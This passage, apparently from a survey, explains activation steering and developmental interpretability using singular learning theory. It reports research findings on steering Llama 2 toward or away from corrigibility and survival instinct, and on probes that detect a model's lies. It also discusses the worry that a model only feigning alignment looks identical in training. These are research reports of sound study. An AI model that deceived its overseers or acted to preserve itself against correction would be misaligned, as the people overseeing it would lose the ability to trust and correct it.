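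This was the most compelling of three attempts, but they also measured the effect systematically. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, the model mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% normally. The vector hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions.

A revised version from October 2024 added tests on newer models. When asked to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, Llama 3 succeeded 66.9% of the time with steering and 41.7% without. But steering also made the writing considerably worse. The continuations were less relevant to the review, and the measure of disfluency rose from about 6 to 15.

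In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make models more truthful. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Most probes did little better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy, about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own answers. The activations therefore contained information about the truth even when the model answered falsely.

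They selected the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in their main setting) and shifted the outputs of these heads as the model generated each token. If θ is the truthful direction for a head and σ the standard deviation of its activations along θ, the shift is

α σ θ

Scaling by σ makes the same α move every head by a comparable amount. They compared several choices of θ. Their main score multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could otherwise do well by always replying "I have no comment." LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights, and 42.3% with the difference of means. In nearly all their other experiments, they used the difference of means as the direction and used the probes only to select which heads to steer.

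On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering doubled the TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The directions also helped slightly on three other question sets, which suggests that they were not specific to TruthfulQA. But when Li and colleagues gave each method the same small amount of data, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering. Using both gave 51.4%.

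*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single pair of prompts with hundreds, and it has become a standard point of comparison. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the last token, the answer letter. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Averaging the differences in activations over many questions cancels the effects specific to each one, including whether the answer was A or B. The method then adds the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

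They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, each with 50 new questions. The effects on the 13-billion-parameter model were often large. Subtracting, omitting and adding the vector gave these average probabilities for the answer that matched the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
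| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Sycophancy is the exception, since adding the vector did not increase it. For corrigibility, steering also added to the effect of a written instruction, which raised the probability to 0.79 on its own and to 0.93 with steering.

Panickssery and colleagues say that steering reduces general ability only minimally. On a test of general knowledge, the model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 0.5, and in the worst case steering removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

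They also found that steering the 7-billion-parameter model worked best around layer 13. The vector from that layer still worked when they added it at some other layers, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by that layer. Wehner and colleagues describe work that links refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, to a single direction.

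### Reading and controlling honesty

Zou and colleagues combined reading and control in their main case study. They extracted an honesty direction by instructing a model to be honest or dishonest about a set of true statements. The direction distinguished the two conditions on new examples with more than 90% accuracy.

Zou and colleagues then turned it into a simple lie detector, an early relative of today's deception probes, by adding up the readings from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one test, the model played a student who had received a D− and destroyed the teacher's gradebook. The detector responded strongly when the model, under pressure to get a good grade, claimed a B+. It also responded when the model was only discussing the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs. They acknowledge that such detectors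 may therefore track the presence of a topic rather than the model's intent.

On TruthfulQA, the usual method of choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability was correct 32.3% of the time, averaged over three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Choosing the answer with the highest reading along a truthfulness direction was correct 56.8% to 60.7% of the time, depending on which examples were used to find the direction. One set of examples came from science exam questions, so that direction was not specific to TruthfulQA.

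The experiment shows that the activations contain information about correctness that the usual way of scoring answers misses. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often knew the right answer and were dishonest. This goes further than the evidence, because a model can fail to use information without intending to deceive.

They also tried to narrow this gap by steering. They took the steering directions from an unrelated set of instructions, with prompts that asked for truthful or untruthful answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Llama 2 Chat.

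| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| A variant of activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed direction | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained adapter | 42.3 | 47.5 |

A contrast vector is computed separately for each input. The researcher runs the question with a truthful prompt and with an untruthful one, then uses the difference between the two activations to steer the answer. This takes more than three times as much computation but gave the best results, while a fixed direction gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points. The adapter came fairly close to the contrast vector with almost no extra computation at run time. Asking the model directly to be more truthful did not help.

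They also trained adapters against power-seeking and immoral behaviour and tested them in text-based games. For the smaller model, the power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and the immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while the average reward hardly changed (19.5 and 19.4). The reductions are modest, but they show that the method can affect a sequence of decisions as well as single answers.

### What newer work has added

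The scheme of Wehner and colleagues makes it easier to see what these early methods had in common.

| Method | Identify | Operationalise | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition (Turner and colleagues) | Subtract activations for one pair of prompts | Vectors at one layer | Add near the start of the prompt |
| Inference-time intervention (Li and colleagues) | Choose heads with probes, then subtract class means | One vector per chosen head | Add at every generated token |
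| Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Average the differences over many pairs | One vector at one layer | Add at every position after the prompt |
| Trained adapter (Zou and colleagues) | Compare contrasting prompts for each training input | Target activations | Change the weights |

These methods all identify a concept by comparing activations for contrasting inputs. Some later methods instead use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the desired responses more likely when added to the activations. Others search a sparse autoencoder for a suitable feature. This lets researchers discover concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but the autoencoder may not have a feature for the concept they need.

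The early methods also mostly assume that the same direction suits every input. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this by dividing a model's activations on questions about corrigibility into clusters and computing a steering vector for each. Many of these vectors differed considerably from the overall one. A single vector may therefore be an average that fits few inputs well. Some researchers replace the vector with a matrix M and a vector b, so that

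h′ = Mh + b

The change then depends on the original value of h. A suitable M and b can match the spread of the positive examples as well as their mean. According to Wehner and colleagues, matrices usually steer more effectively than vectors but can require more computation or lower the quality of the text.

Researchers have also developed new ways to apply a direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations toward the desired direction, which leaves their length unchanged, whereas adding the direction usually changes it. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models toward different human values, includes a method that uses a probe to set the steering strength for each input. Other methods steer only when the activation indicates that steering is needed, which should reduce side effects on unrelated prompts.

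Even so, *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) still describes the difference of means as a widely used way to find a steering direction. The method's simplicity may partly explain its wide use. In an artificial classification task that Wehner and colleagues discuss, more flexible steering functions could control more complex behaviour, but simpler ones were effective with less data.

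## The case for studying training: developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability starts from the training run that produces a network, while most work on circuits and directions starts from the finished network. The agenda that Hoogland and colleagues published in 2023 rests on three premises: a network's structure forms in stages, these stages leave traces in the geometry of the loss landscape, and a structure may be easier to identify as it forms than to decode once training is finished.

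### The 2023 agenda

Most of the evidence for stages came from other people's work. Besides induction heads, Hoogland and colleagues pointed to studies of how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, acquired chess concepts and how small networks learn to store features in superposition. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge, though not all of it, arrives in sudden transitions to make transitions a useful way to organise the subject. Testing this was one of their first priorities.

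The premise about geometry is more theoretical. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives a simple example. If the input to a ReLU neuron is negative for every training example, the neuron is dead and always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing the loss, so the loss landscape is flat in those directions. Someone who measured only the landscape could tell that part of the network was idle. *SLT for AI Safety*, a 2025 post on the same research programme, goes much further and predicts that understanding the geometry will turn out to be equivalent to understanding the internal structure, which the dead neuron example falls far short of showing.

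Hoogland supports the third premise with an argument from embryology. As a zebrafish embryo grows, its cells specialise at a series of branching points, and each cell passes through far fewer of these points than there are cell types. Ten successive two-way branchings are enough to distinguish 1,024 end states. If networks develop similarly, a researcher who understood each transition would have much less to explain than one who studied only the finished network. This advantage depends on the transitions being few and separate, which is an empirical question.

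In a comment on Hoogland and colleagues' agenda, alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a different reason to study transitions. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so people watching it can extrapolate and have time to react. Extrapolation fails during sudden changes, so those are the moments safety researchers most need to detect. This argument holds even if transitions are no easier to interpret than finished networks.

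The practical aims were to detect when a structural change happens, find which weights it involves, and relate it to the structures already present. Evaluators and circuit researchers would then know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could also stop or change training before a dangerous capability or misaligned goal had fully formed.

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too infrequent, so that induction heads form suddenly but almost everything else forms gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, which would mean reinterpreting the whole network every time. Or the structures might be so isolated from each other that understanding each one would not add up to understanding the model. They thought there was substantial evidence against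 the third possibility, because models can reach excellent performance even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace of the parameters. They offered no comparable evidence on the other three.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on mathematical approaches to alignment, later reviewed the agenda and doubted that it should centre on transitions. She thought singular learning theory (SLT) might explain how networks generalise, whether or not transitions are important, and that this possibility deserved more emphasis.

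### What the theory adds to a series of checkpoints

Researchers can apply interpretability tools to a series of checkpoints without using SLT. Naomi Saphra, a researcher on language models, had already urged people to do this, and most of the work that Kendiukhov reviews is of this kind. When a reader raised Saphra's proposal, Hoogland agreed that the first phase of the agenda would look much like it. He said the main difference was the agenda's emphasis on phase transitions as SLT describes them.

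Researchers in the narrower programme model stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, as if it were Bayesian learning. They do this because SGD is easy to run but hard to analyse, while theorists can say a great deal about Bayesian learning, although nobody can carry it out exactly on a large network. They use SLT to predict how the Bayesian learner would develop and to design measurements, then check whether the predictions and measurements work on networks trained in the ordinary way.

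The extra theory gives researchers a measurement they can use without knowing in advance what to look for. A researcher who tracks prefix matching across checkpoints will see induction heads form but could miss other changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe their measure as an "unsupervised" alternative to such purpose-built scores. It can indicate that something has changed, but researchers then have to find out what.

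The same theory also applies to a single snapshot of a network. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland told the podcast host Filan that developmental interpretability is one part of a larger effort to use SLT for alignment. Another part is the study of how the geometry around a trained network changes when the data change. This work need not involve the network's training history.

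### Singular models and the volume of good solutions

Much of classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect on those predictions. (Formally, the map from parameters to probability distributions is one-to-one, and the Fisher information matrix, which measures the effect of small changes, is positive definite everywhere.) A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular, as the dead neuron shows.

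Sumio Watanabe, the mathematician who founded SLT, found a way to measure how singular a model is. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his measure to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Let w\* be a local minimum of the loss L, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w\*) be the excess loss of a nearby parameter setting w. Now choose a small tolerance ε and let vol(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose excess loss is below ε. This volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, and for small ε it usually follows a power law:

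vol(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A low value means the volume shrinks slowly, so many changes to the parameters barely raise the loss.

Three cases can be worked out by hand. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near the minimum looks like a bowl. In the simplest example,

K = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²

and the settings with K < ε fill a ball of radius √ε. The volume of a d-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so vol(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. Each parameter contributes one half.

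Next, take a model with two parameters, u and v, that multiplies its input by u + v, where the correct multiplier is zero. The squared error gives K = (u + v)². Every point on the line u + v = 0 is a perfect solution, and the settings with K < ε form a strip of width √(2ε) along that line. The strip's area within any fixed region is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. This means the two-parameter model is only as complex as a regular model with one parameter.

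Finally, suppose a model with one parameter multiplies its input by u², and the correct multiplier is again zero. Then K = u⁴, and K < ε whenever u is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Only u = 0 is a perfect solution, but the loss is so flat around it that the parameter counts for half as much as usual.

The last column of the table shows how much of the volume remains when the tolerance falls to a sixteenth of its former value.

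| Excess loss K | Settings with K < ε | λ | Volume left |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc of radius √ε | 1 | 1/16 |
| (u + v)² | Strip of width √(2ε) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| u⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The coefficient can also be read as an amount of information. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ extra bits to specify a solution with half the error.

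λ depends only on how the volume scales, while the breadth of a valley affects the constant c. Hoogland and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that thinking of λ as breadth can mislead. For example, the bowls K = u² and K = 100u² have very different breadths, but both have λ = 1/2. Conversely, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that researchers commonly use to measure curvature, can miss differences in scaling. At the origin it is zero for both u⁴ + v⁴, where λ = 1/2, and u²v⁴, where λ = 1/4.

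For more complicated losses, Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which K is locally a product of even powers,

K = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) … u_d^(2k_d)

while the change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ … u_d^h_d. The coefficient is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all the coordinates that appear in K and all the local charts that cover the solution. For K = u²v⁴, which already has the right form, every h is zero and the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4. If several coordinates tie for the smallest value, as in K = u²v², the volume law gains a factor of log(1/ε) for each extra one. This correction grows so slowly that most discussions omit it.

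The coefficient also bears on the old puzzle of why large neural networks generalise. In theory, a Bayesian learner using a regular model with d parameters and n training examples will have a loss on new data about d/(2n) higher than that of the best possible parameter setting. With a billion of each, this gap is 0.5, which is large for a loss measured in natural logarithms, yet networks of this size often generalise well. For a singular model, the gap is about λ/n, and λ can be far smaller than d/2. Hoogland presents this as SLT's answer to the puzzle, at least for Bayesian learners with a great deal of data, tested on the same kind of data they trained on.

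### From simple solutions to complex ones

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the parameters. It starts with a prior φ(w), a distribution over all settings, and multiplies the density at each one by the probability that the model with those parameters gives to the training data. If Lₙ(w) is the average loss on n examples, this probability is e^(−nLₙ(w)), because the loss is a negative logarithm. The result, after rescaling to make the total equal to one, is the posterior. The share of the posterior that falls in a region W is proportional to

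Z(W) = ∫ e^(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

with the integral taken over W. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z(W), so the region with the lowest free energy has the largest share. The name comes from physics, where free energy balances a system's energy against its entropy.

The volume law shows what the free energy depends on. Around a solution w\*, a setting with excess loss K carries a weight of about e^(−nLₙ(w\*)) × e^(−nK). The second factor is close to one when K is well below 1/n and close to zero when K is well above it. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nLₙ(w\*)) times the volume of settings with excess loss below 1/n, and by the volume law that volume is about c(1/n)^λ. Taking the negative logarithm gives

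F ≈ n Lₙ(w\*) + λ log n

plus terms that matter less as n grows. Watanabe proved this rigorously under certain technical conditions. The first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises complexity.

The two penalties grow at different rates, and this can make the learner change its mind. Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but that its λ is higher by 10. The complex solution gains 0.01n from its better fit and loses 10 log n from its complexity, so the preference flips when

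0.01n = 10 log n, or n / log n = 1,000

| Examples n | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Simple |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Complex |

The flip comes abruptly, near n = 9,100. The odds in favour of a region depend exponentially on its free energy, so in this example they go from 99 to 1 for the simple solution at about 8,600 examples to 99 to 1 against it at about 9,640. The learner switches solutions within roughly a tenth of the data it has seen, without any sudden change in the data. This is a phase transition in the sense of SLT, and the trade-off behind it is called internal model selection. A series of such transitions would take the learner through solutions of falling loss and rising complexity.

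SGD follows a single path through the parameters and has no posterior, so this argument does not apply to it directly. The conjecture is that the number of training steps plays a role similar to n, because the same landscape shapes both processes. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call the idea that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

The conjecture suggests a way to divide a training run into stages. If training moves from the neighbourhood of one solution to that of another, the LLC should change during the move and level off when the network settles. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and treated the plateaus in the curve as boundaries between developmental stages.

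### How to estimate the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume of low-loss settings directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained parameters and measure how much the loss rises. Their estimate is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ [ average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w\*) ]

where the average runs over settings w drawn from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖² )

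This is a posterior with two modifications. The inverse temperature β reduces the influence of the data so that the samples spread out further. Lau and colleagues set it to 1/log n, which is about 0.11 for 10,000 examples. The γ term acts like a spring that pulls the samples back toward w\*. Without it, they could drift to another solution, and the estimate would no longer describe w\*.

To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from w = w\*, each step changes w by

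Δw = (η/2) [ −nβ ∇L_m(w) + γ(w\* − w) ] + noise

Here η is the step size and L_m is the loss on a small random batch of m examples. The first term in the brackets pushes w toward lower loss, the second is the spring, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in each coordinate. The noise keeps w from sliding back to the bottom of the valley, so w wanders around the region and spends more time where there are many good settings.

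The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the loss Lₙ(w\*) of the trained network.
2. Run SGLD from w\* and record the batch loss at every step.
3. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing, and average the rest.
4. Subtract Lₙ(w\*) and multiply by nβ.

The last step follows from the volume law. If the volume of settings with excess loss below K is proportional to K^λ, then the density of settings at K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampling distribution multiplies this density by e^(−nβK), which gives K a mean of λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers λ. This ignores the spring, which has to be weak enough not to distort the result. For example, with 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the perturbed networks have an average loss 0.05 above that of the trained one, the estimate of λ is about 54.

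The sampler needs careful tuning. If the steps are too small, it does not explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the values can diverge. If the sampler finds a region with a lower loss than the starting point, the estimate can even be negative, although the true coefficient never is. Sampling also takes considerable compute. For a language model with only about three million parameters, the 2024 study by Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU hours to run 20 separate chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint.

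Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions between them. These networks have highly singular loss landscapes, and mathematicians have an exact formula for their learning coefficients. The estimates agreed well with the formula for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Nobody knows the true value for a transformer, so researchers mostly compare estimates made with the same settings. They disagree about how far to trust those comparisons.

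### One component, one kind of data

A single number for a whole network gives little information about where a change happened or what caused it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) narrowed the measure in two ways.

Suppose that v\* stands for the trained weights of one component, such as an attention head, and u\* for all the other weights in the network. The weight-refined LLC holds u\* fixed and asks how the volume of good settings for v alone shrinks as the tolerance falls. The data-refined LLC varies all the weights but measures the loss on some other body of data, such as computer code. Combining the two gives

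λ(w\*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ] as ε → 0

where V is the set of weights that may vary, q′ is the chosen data distribution, and vol(ε) is the volume of settings v near v\* that change the loss on q′ by less than ε. The estimator hardly changes. SGLD updates only the weights in V, and all the losses come from q′.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as how much information a component holds about the patterns in that data. If they are right, an induction head should have a higher refined LLC on code than on general text, because code contains a lot of repetition, while a head that has memorised phrases rare in code should have a lower one. They found both effects in a small transformer.

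The refined LLCs of different components do not generally add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the example with K = (u + v)², fixing u leaves an ordinary quadratic in v, so v has a refined LLC of 1/2, and likewise for u. The LLC for both together is also 1/2, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. A refined LLC therefore describes how tightly the rest of the network constrains a component, not the component's share of a fixed total.

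### Equal loss, different networks

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) begins its case for using this theory in safety work with the familiar problem that networks with equal training loss may behave differently in new situations. Hoogland's example is the standard worry that a model only pretending to share its developers' aims may look the same during training as one that really shares them.

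Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that most alignment methods work by changing what a model trains on. Instruction tuning uses examples of tasks with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences between responses. The data developers choose shape the landscape, which in turn shapes the structures that form. Since developers understand little of this process, they have no firm basis for predicting how a model will behave far from its training data. The researchers also note that further training can easily undo current safety training, which suggests that its changes are shallow.

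Free energy explains why perfect training data would not be enough on their own. Suppose that developers have written such data, so that the solution with the lowest loss is exactly what they want. That solution has to represent many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions, so its λ is high. A cruder solution follows the rules on most training inputs and has a slightly higher loss but a lower λ. With the numbers from the earlier example, a Bayesian learner would prefer the cruder solution until it had seen about 9,100 examples.

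More data would eventually solve that problem unless the two solutions have the same loss. In that case the simpler one is always favoured, and its advantage grows with n. If the coefficients differ by 10, the odds in its favour are roughly n¹⁰ to 1, or 10³⁰ to 1 after a thousand examples. Whether this is good depends on which solution is simpler. The coefficients depend on the data, which suggests a remedy. Wang and Murfet use a measure called susceptibility to try to choose training data that raise the LLC of the solution they do not want.

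There is some evidence that the LLC can distinguish networks that the training loss cannot. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, but the estimated LLCs still differed, and settings that produced lower LLCs also produced higher accuracy on new images. However, these images were of the same kind as the training images, while the safety claim concerns behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In those situations, a lower LLC need not mean better behaviour, because the simpler solution may be the dangerous one.

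The coefficient also measures simplicity only relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as one that returns its input, and f₂ a huge table of random values. The model computes the random table near w = 0, where w⁸ barely changes and the learning coefficient is 1/16. It computes the simple function near w = 1, where the coefficient is 1/2. By this measure, the random table is simpler. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and suspect that the learning coefficient is closer to the length of a program in real networks, but this remains a conjecture.

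Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections to the approach. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making models more capable. They reply that engineers improved the steam engine for decades by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, boilers exploded, and safety came to require a theory of heat. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated for anyone to understand in enough depth. They concede that this is quite plausible, but point to the interpretable features that sparse autoencoders have found in large models as a reason not to give up. The steam engine analogy is a fair argument for having some theory of how training data shape a network, but it does not show that SLT is the right one. That depends on whether SLT's measurements detect real changes in real training runs.

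## How internal structure forms during training

Researchers have watched internal structure form in many training runs, mostly of small models. The best-documented case is still the induction head, which researchers found without using SLT.

### The induction window

Olsson and colleagues scored each model's attention heads at a series of checkpoints. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. In-context learning, measured as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, improved in the same window. The difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability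 late in a text as near its start.

The change left a visible bump in the loss curve, but it did not improve every prediction. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the model got much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". Induction heads would cause both changes.

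Timing alone is weak evidence of a causal link, and Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. They point out that models might be learning a general ability to combine layers at this stage, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Their experiment with blended keys helps to test this explanation. With blended keys, even one-layer models made the jump, and deeper models made it sooner. Since a one-layer model has only one attention layer, learning to combine layers can't be the whole explanation. The experiment is causal evidence about how the ability forms in small models, but other mechanisms may also contribute in larger ones.

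### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used plateaus in the LLC to divide the training of two small models into stages, then used other measurements to find out what changed in each stage. One of the models, a two-layer attention-only language model with about three million parameters, went through five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
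| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | After 17,000 | Nothing found |

Their other model had about 50,000 parameters and was trained on linear regression instead of language. Each input was a series of example pairs (x, y) that followed a linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict the next y. They again used the LLC to divide training into five stages. In the first 1,000 steps the model learned to predict zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually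 large ones, while many weights in its final normalisation layer fell to zero. As with the language model, they found nothing that corresponded to the last stage.

Eight of the ten stages therefore coincided with a change that the researchers could identify. This is encouraging, and retraining from other random seeds gave similar stage boundaries. But the researchers chose many of their measurements based on earlier findings about what such models learn. They also do not claim to have shown that changes in the landscape cause changes in structure, or the reverse. They expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up in the LLC of a whole network.

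The LLC also fell in some stages, including the one in which previous-token heads formed, whereas in the usual trade-off between loss and complexity it rises. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem to explain these stages fully.

### Heads that develop differently

Wang and colleagues followed individual heads in the same kind of language model, which has eight heads per layer. The heads' refined LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head the researchers had identified by other means. These types included previous-token, current-token and induction heads, as well as "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens that are not always adjacent. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised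 more sequences had higher refined LLCs.

The measure also distinguished heads of the same type. The model's two induction heads had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Ablation confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

The most interesting result is a previously undescribed circuit in an architecture that researchers had studied closely. Wang and colleagues suspected that multigram heads in the first layer stop encoding some simple sequences in order to support the second layer's processing of complex ones. To measure only what a head encodes about simple sequences, they computed the refined LLC on the outputs of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only those sequences. From the third stage on, the values for the first-layer multigram heads fell relative to their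 values on ordinary text.

The researchers then checked the idea with path patching. One second-layer head specialises in closing brackets. When they replaced its input from the first-layer multigram heads with average values, the model got worse at closing nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses. This effect appeared at about the time they had predicted. For parentheses with nothing nested inside, it was small by the end of training. The study used developmental measurements to decide where to look and circuit methods to test the resulting idea, which is how Hoogland and colleagues had hoped the two programmes would work together.

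### Solutions that appear and then fade

Structures can also disappear. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a similar task, in which the examples in each input followed one of M fixed rules. A model can solve this in two ways. It can memorise the rules, weight each one by

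e^(−E/2σ²)

where E is the rule's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, and predict with the weighted average. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting a linear rule, which works just as well for rules outside the training set. Memorising always gives a lower loss on the training rules, though the advantage shrinks as M grows.

Transformers trained on only a few rules began memorising immediately. With between 16 and 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new rules fell and later rose again. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. In the middle range, a developer would therefore have to stop training at the right moment to get a model that generalises, because longer training would produce one that had memorised.

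Carroll and colleagues explain this with the same trade-off, in which training favours the simpler solution (here ridge regression) at first and the more accurate one later. They could not estimate the LLC of an abstract algorithm, so they estimated it for the fully trained transformers. The LLC of the transformers that had memorised rose with M. It passed the LLC of the ridge regression models at about the point where the temporary solution began to appear, as it should if their explanation is right.

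Above 32 rules, the LLC of the memorising models stopped rising, which the researchers had not expected. The theory also implies that models should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorisation for any finite number of rules, but models trained on 362 or more never did. They may have lacked the capacity or the training time, or SGD may differ from Bayesian learning in this respect.

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* reported that in-context learning can fade when a model can also store the answers in its weights. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found that a hybrid of the two strategies replaces it.

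### Stages in reinforcement learning

All these models learned to predict, but developers also train models by reinforcement, rewarding them for what they do. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They proved that, under certain conditions, an idealised Bayesian learner faces the same trade-off with loss replaced by regret, the gap between the reward an agent can expect and the best possible reward.

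They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid, controlled by a network with 15 convolutional layers. In one run, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent went through three phases:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It still headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way.
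3. It went directly to the cheese.

Because there were only 14,520 possible states, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly. It fell sharply at each transition while the estimated LLC rose sharply, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They had predicted this from the theory, though a prediction that complexity will rise as performance improves is fairly easy to satisfy. In the third phase the LLC drifted down again in every run, while the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

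### Progress that the loss does not show

Much of the evidence on how structure forms comes from work that does not use singular learning theory (SLT). A well-known example is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Researchers often study it with modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learns for this task and used it to define progress measures, which track how far the network's performance depends on that algorithm. The measures showed the algorithm developing gradually while accuracy on new examples was still poor. Accuracy jumped only towards the end, as the memorised solution faded. A sudden change in behaviour can thus result from gradual internal changes. Researchers can define such measures only after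 they understand the finished mechanism.

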